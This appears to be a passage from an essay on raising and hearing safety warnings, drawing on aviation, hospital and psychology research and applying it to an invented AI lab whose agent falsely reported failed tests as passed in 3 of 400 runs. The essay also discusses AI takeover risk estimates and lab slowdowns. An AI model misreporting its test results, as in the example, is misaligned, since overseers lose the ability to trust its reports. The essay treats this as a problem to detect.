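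NC State University's *why do leaders like bootlickers* (2025) reports a similar penalty in a more recent field study and scenario experiment. Leaders tended to see challenges from employees as a threat and to give the challenger less freedom and power. They took supportive comments as a sign of shared goals and gave the supporter more. The field study covered 143 managers taking business degrees in China and 266 of their employees, according to AlphaGalileo's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line*. The researchers had predicted that leaders would feel less threatened by a challenge from someone who also helped them with their work, and their predictions mostly held.

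An evaluator who sincerely supports the goal can say so while challenging the plan, for example, "I want this release to succeed, and I don't think we can trust the agent's test reports yet." The manager may remember only the support, so the evaluator shouldn't bury the challenge under praise.

### Hints, directness and tone

Junior people often soften a warning so much that they no longer ask for any action. In January 1982, the first officer of Air Florida flight 90 said several times during take-off from Washington that the engine readings did not seem right, but he did not tell the captain to stop. Ice had blocked the sensors, so the gauges showed more thrust than the engines were producing. The captain continued the take-off, and the aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people.

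The linguist Charlotte Linde studied this kind of softening, called mitigation, in *The Quantitative Study of Communicative Success* (1988). In transcripts of accidents and simulator flights, she found that crew members softened their speech more when they addressed a superior, and that the rest of the crew was less likely to take up softened suggestions. A listener who gets only a hint has to work out that there is a problem, that it is serious and that the speaker wants something done. A busy captain can miss any of these, as can a release manager who hears from an evaluator only that "a few runs looked a bit odd".

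A warning can be direct without being an order. Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked airline pilots how they would get a colleague to correct a problem in flight. Captains tended to choose commands, while first officers tended to hint. But when pilots judged which requests would work, they favoured statements of a shared obligation, such as "we need to turn right now". With this wording, the speaker tells the colleague what to do and why it concerns them both, without questioning who is in charge. The wording also presents the speaker as a partner, which fits the experiments with auditors.

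*React, reframe and engage* (Barlow, Watson and Morse, 2023) gave hospital staff two written scenarios in which someone raised a safety concern with them. The study randomly varied the speaker's seniority and profession, whether other people were present, and whether the speaker's tone was accommodating, meaning adapted to the listener. All groups were more likely to respond positively to the accommodating tone, while the effect of seniority depended on the listener's own profession. SIOP's *The Bridge*, a research review from a society of workplace psychologists, lists respectful and humble wording, along with the speaker's expertise, credibility and status, among the things that make leaders more likely to endorse a concern.

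These results concern how listeners say they would respond to a polite speaker, so they don't justify ignoring a rude one. They are also compatible with firm requests, since "please stop, I think that's the wrong dose" is both courteous and clear. A polite tone is most useful for preventing defensive reasoning, in which a manager argues about the evaluator's manner instead of examining the three runs.

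### NASA's "Yes, if" and the objection to it

NASA's *Yes, If Program* recommends that safety staff who are asked "Is this possible?" answer "Yes, if…" rather than "No, because…". Tracy Dillinger, who managed the agency's safety culture programme, developed a coin for Bryan O'Connor, then NASA's safety chief, to give to staff who follow the rule. "Yes, if" gives the manager a condition to meet instead of an obstacle to argue with. In terms of the experiments, this wording makes the safety engineer sound like a partner without removing the warning.

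One recipient, Katie Cranor, worked on a balloon that NASA planned to fly from New Zealand for more than 100 days. The balloon might have passed over populated areas several times, and the usual analysis showed that the danger to the public would exceed NASA's limit. Cranor led development of a new analysis that estimated the danger in near real time during launch, flight and descent. This allowed the mission to go ahead without anyone waiving the safety requirements.

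The objection to "Yes, if" is that it presumes approval. It makes the safety engineer responsible for finding a way to proceed, and some projects have no acceptable way. A team under pressure can also treat the approval as settled and negotiate the conditions down to what it can finish on schedule. The balloon case answers part of this objection, because the mission was a no-go until the new analysis existed. However, someone could also get below a safety limit by changing the analysis until it gave the desired answer, so the method is only as reliable as the independent check on the new figures.

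A more recent award shows that the rule doesn't have to end in approval. The strain sensors on NASA's X-59, an experimental supersonic aircraft, drifted when the sun heated them, which restricted when the aircraft could fly. NASA's *Chavez Receives Yes, If Award for Commitment to X-59 Mission Success* describes how the engineer Ivan Chavez looked for alternatives after many colleagues insisted there were none. The team considered flying earlier in the day, launching from other places and replacing the sensors. Chavez also raised the hazards of these ideas, and the team was still working on a solution when he received the award in 2026. Both accounts are award citations, so they can't show how often conditions were dropped after somebody had said yes.

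A "Yes, if" answer works best when the speaker can name a condition that would make the plan safe, and when the plan stops if that condition isn't met. If nobody knows of such a condition, the accurate answer is "No", or "Not until we understand this". Whether the evaluator should have to find the condition depends on who must prove safety.

### Rewording the three false reports

In the invented example, the evaluators found no false report of a passed test in 397 of the 400 runs. Calling the agent "99.25 per cent correct" would sound reassuring but be inaccurate, because the agent could have made other mistakes in those 397 runs, and many of them may have contained no failed test to misreport. "We found no false report in 99.25 per cent of runs" is accurate, but it still draws attention away from the three runs that matter, in which the evaluators did find one.

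Another version scales the 0.75 per cent rate up to "about 7,500 false reports per million tasks". This makes the scale easier to imagine, and a manager is less likely to dismiss it. But it makes an estimate from three cases sound like a measurement of a million tasks. It also assumes that the test runs resemble the tasks customers will set.

The 95 per cent interval for the rate of false reports runs from 0.15 to 2.2 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower limit, a sample of 400 runs would contain three or more false reports only about one time in 40. If it were at the upper limit, three or fewer would be about equally rare. Rates between these limits fit the data reasonably well, so the number per million could be from about 1,500 to 22,000. With that range and the assumption about customers' tasks, the second version is accurate, but it still gives the manager no guidance on what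 to do.

A third version makes a request, with a condition, an owner and a date:

> In 3 of 400 runs, the agent reported that failed tests had passed. We don't know why. If these runs are typical, the true rate is probably between 0.15 and 2.2 per cent. I want us to make the release date, and we can if, by Thursday, the head of testing traces all three cases to the test software and shows that a fix works. If the cause is the agent, or we still don't know by then, we should hold the release and meet again on Friday.

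This wording is as accurate as the corrected second version and gives the manager much more to act on. It supports the goal, as a partner would, without hinting or leaving the decision open. It also avoids the main danger of "Yes, if" because it includes what happens if the condition isn't met. No experiment described here tested a message with all these parts, so its advantage over the other versions is an inference from studies of each part.

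The condition is strict because, if the agent learned in training to report success regardless of the outcome, correcting these three cases wouldn't remove the habit. The evaluator should also speak to the head of testing before sending the message, because someone who first learns of a task from an email to the release manager may not accept it.

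## How listeners defend themselves, and what useful listening consists of

The release manager may thank the evaluator for a clear message about the three false reports and still respond in a way that keeps anyone from finding out what caused them. The organisational psychologist Chris Argyris studied such responses for decades, mostly among executives and consultants. He called the thinking behind them defensive reasoning, because it protects people from embarrassment or threat and lets them avoid testing their own premises. Psychologists who study cockpit recordings have classified what listeners say and do after a warning, which is easier to check than what they were thinking.

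### What managers believe they do and what they do

In *Theory in Practice* (1974), Argyris and the philosopher Donald Schön distinguished people's espoused theory, the principles they say they follow, from their theory-in-use, the rules that would explain what they actually do. A release manager may sincerely say that anyone at the lab can stop a launch. But if the manager cross-examines everyone who tries, the rule in use is closer to "you can stop a launch if you can beat me in an argument". Colleagues often see the difference before the manager does.

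Argyris thought four values govern most people's behaviour once a conversation becomes threatening: staying in control, winning, suppressing negative feelings and being as rational as possible. A manager who wants to win states a conclusion but not the reasoning behind it, since others could attack the reasoning. To avoid a scene, the manager also keeps quiet about any suspicion of the evaluator's motives. The evaluator can't correct a suspicion that nobody has voiced, so the manager goes on believing it and interprets the next warning in light of it.

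People who reason like this can still fix problems, within limits. A thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room gets too cold is an example of what Argyris called single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would include asking whether the thermostat is set to the right temperature. In the invented example, repairing the test software would be single-loop learning. Asking why the lab's plans rely on an agent's own account of its tests would be double-loop learning, and could embarrass whoever wrote the plans.

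Argyris argued in *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (1991) that successful professionals are especially prone to defensive reasoning. The consultants he studied had excellent degrees and had rarely failed, so they had never learned how to learn from failure. They were keen to improve their clients' organisations, but when a manager asked them to examine their own part in a disappointing project, they blamed the client and their own leaders. AI labs hire many people with similar records, although Argyris did not study them.

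A whole group can make a topic undiscussable. This starts when someone in charge sends a mixed message, such as "take all the time you need, but remember how much depends on this date", and then acts as if it were consistent. Nobody can point out the contradiction without seeming to accuse a superior, so people stop mentioning it. Argyris added that they also can't discuss their silence, because this would lead back to the contradiction. The team can then review other matters frankly but can't discuss whether the date can move.

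### A release review in two columns

Argyris asked people to write down a difficult conversation in two columns, with the words on the right and their unspoken thoughts on the left. Here the release manager has done this honestly after an invented review:

| What the manager thought but did not say | What they said |
|---|---|
| Nine days to go. Please let this be small. | The manager asked, "How solid is this?" |
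| It's the test software again. This team always finds something. | The evaluator answered, "Three runs in 400. We don't know the cause." |
| That should settle it without an argument. | The manager said, "Let's keep an eye on it after launch." |
| Good. It can't have been serious. | The evaluator said, "All right, if someone is watching it." |

The right-hand column looks like a polite, reasonable conversation. The left-hand column contains two claims that the evaluator could have helped to check, that the test software caused the false reports and that the evaluators exaggerate. The manager then treats the evaluator's agreement as evidence that the problem was minor. But the evaluator may have agreed only because arguing seemed futile, and would have a left-hand column of unspoken thoughts too. Nobody has said who will monitor the agent or what they would have to see before acting.

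Argyris wanted people to state their reasoning and ask others to test it. The manager could have said, "I suspect the test software because it failed twice last month. What would we see if I'm wrong?" This expresses the manager's view in a way the evaluator can answer. Reading the left-hand column aloud wouldn't help much, since telling evaluators that they always find something invites them to defend themselves.

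### How well the account has held up

Argyris drew on cases that people wrote about themselves, recordings of meetings, and long projects in firms where he was also trying to change how people behaved. He reported that almost everyone he studied acted on the same four values. The theory makes it easy to treat a person who rejects the diagnosis as defensive, so this consistency is weaker evidence than it seems. The written cases also depend on memory. The exercise may still help expose untested assumptions, but Argyris's cases can't show that teams trained in his methods catch more hazards than other teams.

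Experiments on self-affirmation test the narrower idea that people resist information when it threatens their view of themselves as competent and good. The psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988 that reminding people of something else they value should make the threat easier to bear. In a typical experiment, some participants write for a few minutes about a value that matters to them, while others write about one that doesn't. Everyone then reads unwelcome information. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000), Cohen, Aronson and Steele found that affirmed participants were more open to evidence against their own views on capital punishment.

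The average effects of self-affirmation are small. Epton, Harris and colleagues pooled experiments on health messages in *The Impact of Self-Affirmation on Health-Behavior Change* (2015). Affirmation increased acceptance of the message by 0.17 standard deviations, intentions to change by 0.14 and actual behaviour change by 0.32. The participants were mostly deciding about their own habits, such as smoking, rather than about a project with a deadline.

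*The Promise and Peril of Self-Affirmation in De-Escalation of Commitment* (Sivanathan, Molden and colleagues, 2008) examines a situation closer to a release decision. Affirmation could make people less likely to put more money into a failing choice, but it could backfire when it concerned the abilities behind the original choice. An evaluator who begins by praising the manager's judgement in planning the release may therefore offer the wrong kind of reassurance. It is probably safer to make the news reflect less on the manager, for instance by pointing out that nobody could have known about the false reports when the lab set the date.

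Being listened to can also make people less defensive. *Listening to understand* (Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues, 2024) describes four experiments that varied how well one person listened while another explained a view on which the two disagreed. Speakers with attentive, well-meaning listeners reflected on their views less defensively, and their views became less extreme. An evaluator could start by asking a manager why the release date matters. However, the manager may hold a less extreme opinion afterwards and still release on time.

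### Six responses to a warning

Few managers will write left-hand columns honestly. Pandolfo and colleagues avoided this problem by classifying only what listeners say and do. Their Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool, or EARS, has six categories, which the table applies to the invented example. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, for three coders who independently classified cockpit conversations. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

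| Response | What the listener does | A release manager's version | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing | Agrees and acts | "The release is on hold until we trace all three." | 0.63 |
| Declining | Understands, but refuses because the request is mistaken or impossible | "I won't hold it. The logs show that all three runs hit the bug we fixed on Monday." | 0.24 |
| Questioning | Checks what the speaker said or asks for more | "How many of the 400 runs had a failed test?" | 0.83 |
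| Elaborating | Adds facts, explanations or possible next steps | "Two of those runs used the old test server." | 0.59 |
| Dismissing | Ignores the concern, brushes it aside or attacks the speaker | "You always find something before a launch." | 0.19 |
| Token listening | Agrees in words but acts otherwise | "Good catch, we'll look into it," after which nobody does | 0.21 |

Implementing, declining, questioning and elaborating all count as engaging with the concern. Implementing doesn't require a reply. When a controller twice mumbled an instruction to Delta 873 to cancel its take-off, the crew stopped without answering. Declining can also be brief. When the crew of LaMia 2933 asked for directions to the runway, the controller answered, "we lost radar signal. I can't see you."

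Questioning and elaborating often occur together. On UPS 1307, the first officer smelled burning wood and asked whether the others could too. The second officer had been smelling it for a couple of seconds. The crew then discussed where the smell was coming from and whether they could see smoke, and correctly concluded that the source was the cargo.

A listener can dismiss a concern without insulting anyone, by changing the subject. On TWA 514, which hit a mountain, the first officer complained that the altimeter reading was jumping around, and the captain started talking about a different instrument. Token listening can also be sincere. The pilot of a small Cessna, who had lost his sense of the aircraft's orientation, told a controller that he was climbing while he was descending. Similarly, a release manager who says "we'll look into it" may mean it but forget once the launch begins.

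### Where the coders disagreed

Pandolfo and colleagues drafted the categories from 45 transcripts and refined them on another 40, merging nine responses into six. Three coders then applied the final version to 110 new transcripts and reached an overall alpha of 0.77. A fourth coder, who had not helped develop the tool, coded 50 of the same transcripts, and the overall alpha was 0.76. Pandolfo and colleagues describe this as substantial agreement.

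Cockpit crews mostly act, ask questions and share information, and coders recognise these responses fairly well. The coders rarely agreed about less common responses, a serious weakness that the overall figure does not show. One coder found 2 cases of declining in the 110 transcripts, while the others found 51 and 72. No coder found more than 16 cases of dismissing or 14 of token listening in over 10,000 lines.

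Pandolfo and colleagues suggest that coders had too little practice with the rare categories, and that responses in those categories often shared a line with others. When all the coders chose different categories, they usually stayed within the same broad group, such as engagement. But a lab that adopted EARS would most want to tell a reasoned refusal from a brush-off, and the tool is weak at identifying both. The lab would need to train its coders on many more examples of each.

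### What good listening did in the cockpit

An older scoring system penalized disagreement even when it was justified. In their study of 172 accidents, Noort and colleagues examined the three conversational turns after each warning and gave 2 points for immediate action, 1 for verbal agreement, 0 for no response and −1 for disagreement. The captain who refused a runway and landed on the Hudson would have scored lower than if he had ignored the controller.

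By this measure, listening was good throughout in 82 of the accidents and repeatedly poor in 33. On flights with worse listening, junior crew members spoke up less and the aircraft tended to suffer more damage. Both relationships were weak, and listening accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in each outcome. A link with damage would be hard to detect anyway, because 97 per cent of the accidents destroyed or substantially damaged the aircraft.

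Noort and colleagues also compared airlines from countries that differ in power distance, the degree to which people accept inequality between ranks. Junior crew members spoke up less where power distance was high, but their seniors were no more likely to listen poorly. This suggests a lab could encourage junior staff to speak without improving how managers respond.

In *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) compared 15 fatal accidents, 15 incidents that only damaged aircraft and 15 that caused neither deaths nor damage, to examine how listening might prevent harm. They concluded that listening helps when it gives the crew a shared and accurate understanding of what is happening, which they call team situation awareness.

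After an engine came off Trans-Air Service 671 in flight, the first officer suggested landing at a military airfield. The captain refused because he thought the runway was too short. The first officer asked the controller, who said it was 4,000 metres long. The captain changed his mind, and they landed safely. His refusal was mistaken but useful, because he gave a reason that his colleague could check, as Argyris wanted managers to do.

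Listeners can also engage with a concern and get it wrong. On Air New Zealand 901, the first officer asked where Mount Erebus was. A guide in the cockpit said it was to the left, the flight engineer agreed, and the aircraft flew into the mountain. The crew had discussed the hazard and reached a shared but false understanding of where it was. In a release review, everyone could likewise agree, without opening the logs, that the test software caused the false reports.

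When listeners don't respond, someone else may have to repeat the warning, which Pandolfo and colleagues call amplifying. One night in 1999, United 1448 got lost in thick fog and reported that it was near an active runway. The controller told its crew to stand by and cleared other aircraft to take off. The crew of US Airways 2998 refused to take off until somebody knew where United was, and the controller then began asking United's crew about its position. An engineer in the release meeting could amplify a warning by saying, "I'm not ready to sign off until we know what caused those three."

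Pandolfo also used EARS in the analysis of 412 incidents that linked good listening to less severe outcomes. Because coders agree poorly on which responses count as declining, the finding is better evidence for asking questions, sharing information and acting than for any particular way of declining.

### Refusing a request and still listening

If reasoned refusal can be good listening, a lab can't judge its managers by how often they say yes. If a manager stopped every release when anyone was worried, even a small warning would cause a delay, and people might hesitate to raise minor concerns. Staff surveys about feeling heard are not a good measure either. *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* (Ren and Schaumberg, 2024) reports 11 studies with 3,396 adults, which fixed or varied how well a listener behaved during a conversation. Speakers learned only afterwards whether the listener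 agreed with them, and they consistently rated those who disagreed as worse listeners.

The Psychologist describes one partial exception, a study in which speakers thought a disagreeing listener had listened well if that person showed respect and interest and explained the disagreement in general terms. But these speakers also thought the listener partly agreed with them. This misunderstanding could be dangerous in a release review, because an evaluator might leave believing that the manager will delay the launch.

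A manager who refuses should therefore do so clearly and show that the refusal responds to the actual concern. The manager could restate the concern until the evaluator confirms that the manager has understood it, then state the decision, give a reason that someone can check, and say what finding would reverse it. The evaluator may still feel unheard, but can check the reason. For example, if the manager says that all three runs hit a bug the lab fixed on Monday, but one of them was on Tuesday, the evaluator has grounds to reopen the question.

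### From the cockpit to a decision that takes weeks

Poor listening may be much more common outside aviation. *Deafening silence?* (Jones and Kelly, 2014) points out that, according to several British public inquiries, staff at failing hospitals had tried to raise concerns, often for a long time, and been ignored by their organisations. At the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, where an inquiry examined severe neglect of patients, the most common response was to acknowledge a concern without correcting the problem. Pandolfo and colleagues suggest that aircrews may respond better because they train in communication, work closely as a team and face the danger themselves. Staff at an AI lab usually lack at least the personal exposure to danger.

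The Cessna pilot's controller could see within seconds that the aircraft was descending, but if a release manager promises to investigate three false reports, weeks may pass before anyone can tell whether the promise was token listening. The meeting transcript would look the same either way. EARS could be adapted for written replies, but a lab would also have to track each concern until somebody had done the work or openly decided not to.

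Hindsight also made the researchers' task easier than a manager's. In developing EARS, they counted a concern only if it was relevant to the cause that investigators later identified, which excludes most false alarms. An AI lab has to respond before anyone knows which concerns are sound, and many will have harmless explanations. Its managers will probably need to decline far more often than pilots do, and nobody has good data on how to do that well.

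Questioning should carry over best, because it is useful whether or not the concern is correct. But it can also be a way to stall, particularly when a manager keeps asking for more data as the release date approaches. The manager in the invented example could avoid this by saying what each answer would change: "If only 30 runs had a failed test, I'll hold the release. How soon can you tell me?"

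## When a frightening warning leads to action and when it leads to fatalism

Close questioning about the three false reports may reveal the evaluator's deeper fear that the lab could lose control of later agents before anyone noticed. A manager who hears this may order an investigation, or may decide that nobody in the room can do anything about so large a danger and go back to the launch plan. Psychologists have studied both reactions since the 1950s, mostly by giving people frightening warnings about their own health.

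### Judging the threat, then the remedy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages persuade some people and put others off. People first judge the threat by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. According to *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019), they may stop thinking about the message if the threat seems small, however good the remedy is. If the threat seems large, they become afraid and judge both response efficacy, which is whether the recommended action would work, and self-efficacy, which is whether they can carry it out.

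People who see a serious threat and believe they can act effectively against it try to control the danger. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives the examples of looking for information and planning to get vaccinated. People who see a serious threat and no workable remedy control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message. Janis and Feshbach identified similar reactions in 1953. As *Appeal to fear in health care* describes them, anxious listeners stop paying attention, become hostile to the messenger, or forget and deny what they heard.

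More detail about the catastrophe would not help a release manager who lacks either kind of efficacy. One manager may doubt that two more weeks of testing would reveal why the agent misreports, and would need to see a test that could do so. Another may be sure the testing would work but expect the chief executive to refuse the delay. That expectation resembles the sense of futility that keeps some employees silent.

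Fatalism can be a way of controlling fear, because someone who decides that nothing can be done no longer has to think about the hazard. But a manager can also reach the same conclusion calmly, through an argument about competitors, and reassurance would not address that argument.

### What the health studies found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled 127 papers and found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of about 0.29 standard deviations. Messages worked better when they also told people what to do about the threat, and when they recommended a one-time action instead of a repeated one. The paper found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

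Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening Communication*, applied a much stricter test, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did. Very few qualified. In these experiments, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. This fits Witte's model better than the later result does, but so few experiments could easily have missed a modest effect of threat alone.

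The dispute over fear appeals continues. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, a later article by Kok and colleagues drew at least seven published comments. Among health bodies, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours using fear, while the Drug Free Action Alliance is convinced that it doesn't work. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) draws on Witte's model to develop a measure of how threatening people find AI, but acknowledges that tests of the model have found no clear proof.

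Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 studies and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of them measured behaviour. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a frightening element and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

Both sides agree that a frightening message is more useful when it includes a remedy. They disagree about whether fear has any effect without one, and the evidence that it does harm is weak. An evaluator who finds a serious hazard should therefore report it even without a solution.

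Most of this research concerns individual health behaviour, which is a poor model of a release decision. Unlike most lab staff, smokers are the main people endangered by their own choice, and they can quit without anyone else's agreement. In a lab, the evaluator who understands the danger usually can't change the release date, and the manager who can change it has no control over what other labs do.

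### How threatened organisations behave

A team can also respond actively to a threat but do the wrong thing. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) reviewed earlier research on individuals, groups and organisations, and argued that under threat all three tend to take in less information, concentrate control in fewer hands and rely on what they already know how to do. This can help with a familiar threat, because the practised response is probably right, but it is dangerous when the situation is new.

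In the invented example, the manager might take the false reports very seriously, restrict the discussion to two deputies and order the lab's standard tests again. Nobody would be in denial, but the standard tests may be unable to detect the habit, and the smaller discussion would exclude the engineer who could have pointed this out.

A lab faces a second threat, that a competitor will release first. The manager knows how to deal with that one, by shipping on time. Witte's model would predict that the manager will act on the commercial threat and avoid confronting the catastrophic one, even if the manager considers the catastrophe far worse. This is an inference from the model, and researchers have not observed it in labs.

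### Experiments on warnings about AI catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, studied 10,800 members of the public and found that those who read warnings about AI catastrophe became more concerned about it and no less concerned about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether such warnings affect how institutions spend money and attention. A lab with six evaluators, for example, has to choose which hazards to test for, even if its staff worry about all of them.

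Warnings are less likely to persuade people who already know the subject. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The survey had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such an event are unusual. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, also found only a slight, inconclusive rise in concern after they read short articles on AI safety. Staff at a frontier lab have probably heard most of the arguments already, so another general warning is unlikely to change much.

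Other experiments come closer to measuring efficacy. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants who read a "doomsday" packet of texts became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that anyone can test AI systems for safety. The data were about 37 times as likely if that confidence had changed as if it had not. The amount of responsibility they assigned to developers seemed to stay the same, though the evidence for that was weaker. Witte's model treats the combination of a greater perceived threat and less faith in a remedy as risky. The reported results don't show whether these readers went on to avoid the subject.

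In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes an experiment from an Oxford master's dissertation that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce it, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, with 9 per cent of its readers rating the existential risk "extremely high", against 2 per cent of those who read nothing. It also did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they thought regulation would work and found the article more credible, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things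 without firm hypotheses. Because it used only one article for each tone, something other than tone could also explain the results.

People who believe a hazard can't be fixed sometimes still act on it. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, gave business decision-makers arguments about bias in AI. Those who read that bias was inescapable tended to abandon the AI and have people review cases by hand, even when engineers could feasibly have reduced the bias. They had an easy alternative to the AI, unlike a lab whose business is building it. The result suggests that calling a hazard unfixable discourages people from trying to fix it, whether or not they respond in some other way.

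Catastrophe messages look weakest when researchers ask people what would make them act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Across six themes, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. But a forced ranking can't show that a message fails, because something has to come last even if every message works. The survey also measured what people said would move them, not what they did. And most respondents, unlike AI engineers, could not act on a warning about catastrophe at work.

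### What a bare probability leaves out

People in AI often summarise the danger as p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that leaders of AI companies have given figures of about 10 to 25 per cent while continuing to develop the technology. Someone could cite 20 per cent as a reason to stop, to race ahead of a more careless rival, or to give up, because the number describes only the threat and not efficacy.

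In November 2026, in the first of three lectures in Toronto, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training models from human feedback. By a takeover, he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and ordinary people would be as unable to stop them as they are to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the real risk is lower because governments will slow development.

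That condition gives listeners a reason to act, because the risk depends on how fast labs go. A headline that mentions only a high risk within three years leaves the condition out. An evaluator can keep it by estimating the risk under both the current plan and the alternative, so that the manager can see how much the alternative would reduce the risk.

Christiano named a specific alternative on a podcast a week later. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he wants labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, if a lab later slowed down for safety, an adversary that had stolen its methods could race ahead. He expects the security work to take months, possibly six to twelve, and thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one. He admitted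 that few people share his view.

Listeners therefore differ greatly in what they can do about the same warning. A security engineer at one of those companies can start improving security right away, while a researcher there can argue for the pause but can't impose it. A member of the Toronto audience can't directly do either. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes another approach, in which a warning becomes useful when it fits people's understanding of how the hazard arises. Christiano's point about theft does this by explaining why weak security now would make it harder to slow down later.

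### "Someone else will build it anyway"

The release manager's fatalistic reply, that someone else will ship first if the lab waits, implies that a competitor will build something equally dangerous and that the lab's own choices therefore make no difference. The first claim is often plausible, but the second doesn't follow from it.

Suppose five labs each have an independent 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 18.5 per cent (1 minus 0.96 to the fifth power). If one lab halves its own risk to 2 per cent, the total falls to 16.8 per cent. Most of the danger remains, but if the catastrophe would kill a million people, that fall of 1.7 percentage points saves about 17,000 lives on average.

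If the lab shares its method and all five labs halve their risk, the total falls to 9.6 per cent, about five times the improvement from one lab acting alone. This calculation assumes that the labs' risks are independent. If every lab's agents have the same flaw, fixing it at one lab achieves less, because the same disaster would probably happen at another, and sharing the fix becomes more important.

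A more serious version of the argument is that a careful lab makes things worse by quitting. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposes that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60 per cent if a competitor does. Quitting would then double the risk of a bad outcome, from 20 to 40 per cent.

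Labs can also slow down without quitting. Suppose a delay would cut the careful lab's own risk from 20 to 15 per cent, but with a 10 per cent chance that the careless rival, whose risk is 40 per cent, overtakes it. The overall risk would still fall to 17.5 per cent (0.9 × 15 plus 0.1 × 40). The delay would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of being overtaken reached 20 per cent. If the delay cut the lab's own risk only to 19 per cent, that limit would be about 5 per cent. The argument from competition therefore depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk and how close the rival is. Its weak point is the 60 per cent figure, because every lab can believe that its rivals are the careless ones and race for that reason.

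Many people inside the labs accept that competition is a real constraint without concluding that they are powerless. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. Such a statement can also make it harder for an engineer to mistake other people's silence for agreement. *What if we just didn't build AGI* suggests that everyone might privately think the race is mad while nobody wants to be the one who urges caution.

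The inevitability argument is even weaker for the three false reports. Much of the danger is that this lab will rely on its own agent's reports about the lab's safety work, and a competitor's release would not make those reports more reliable.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that developers' choices change the odds. On 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, mainly to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted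 the delay. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated how much time this would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model makes the figure slightly too low. Other research at the company continues in the meantime. The waiting periods do more, if companies keep to them throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development:

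| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figures are not an independent check. They explain that the delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

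Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with an estimate of two to three days, because a company can give up a good part of its lead while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. Critics have focused on the effect on when those capabilities arrive. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver should stop.

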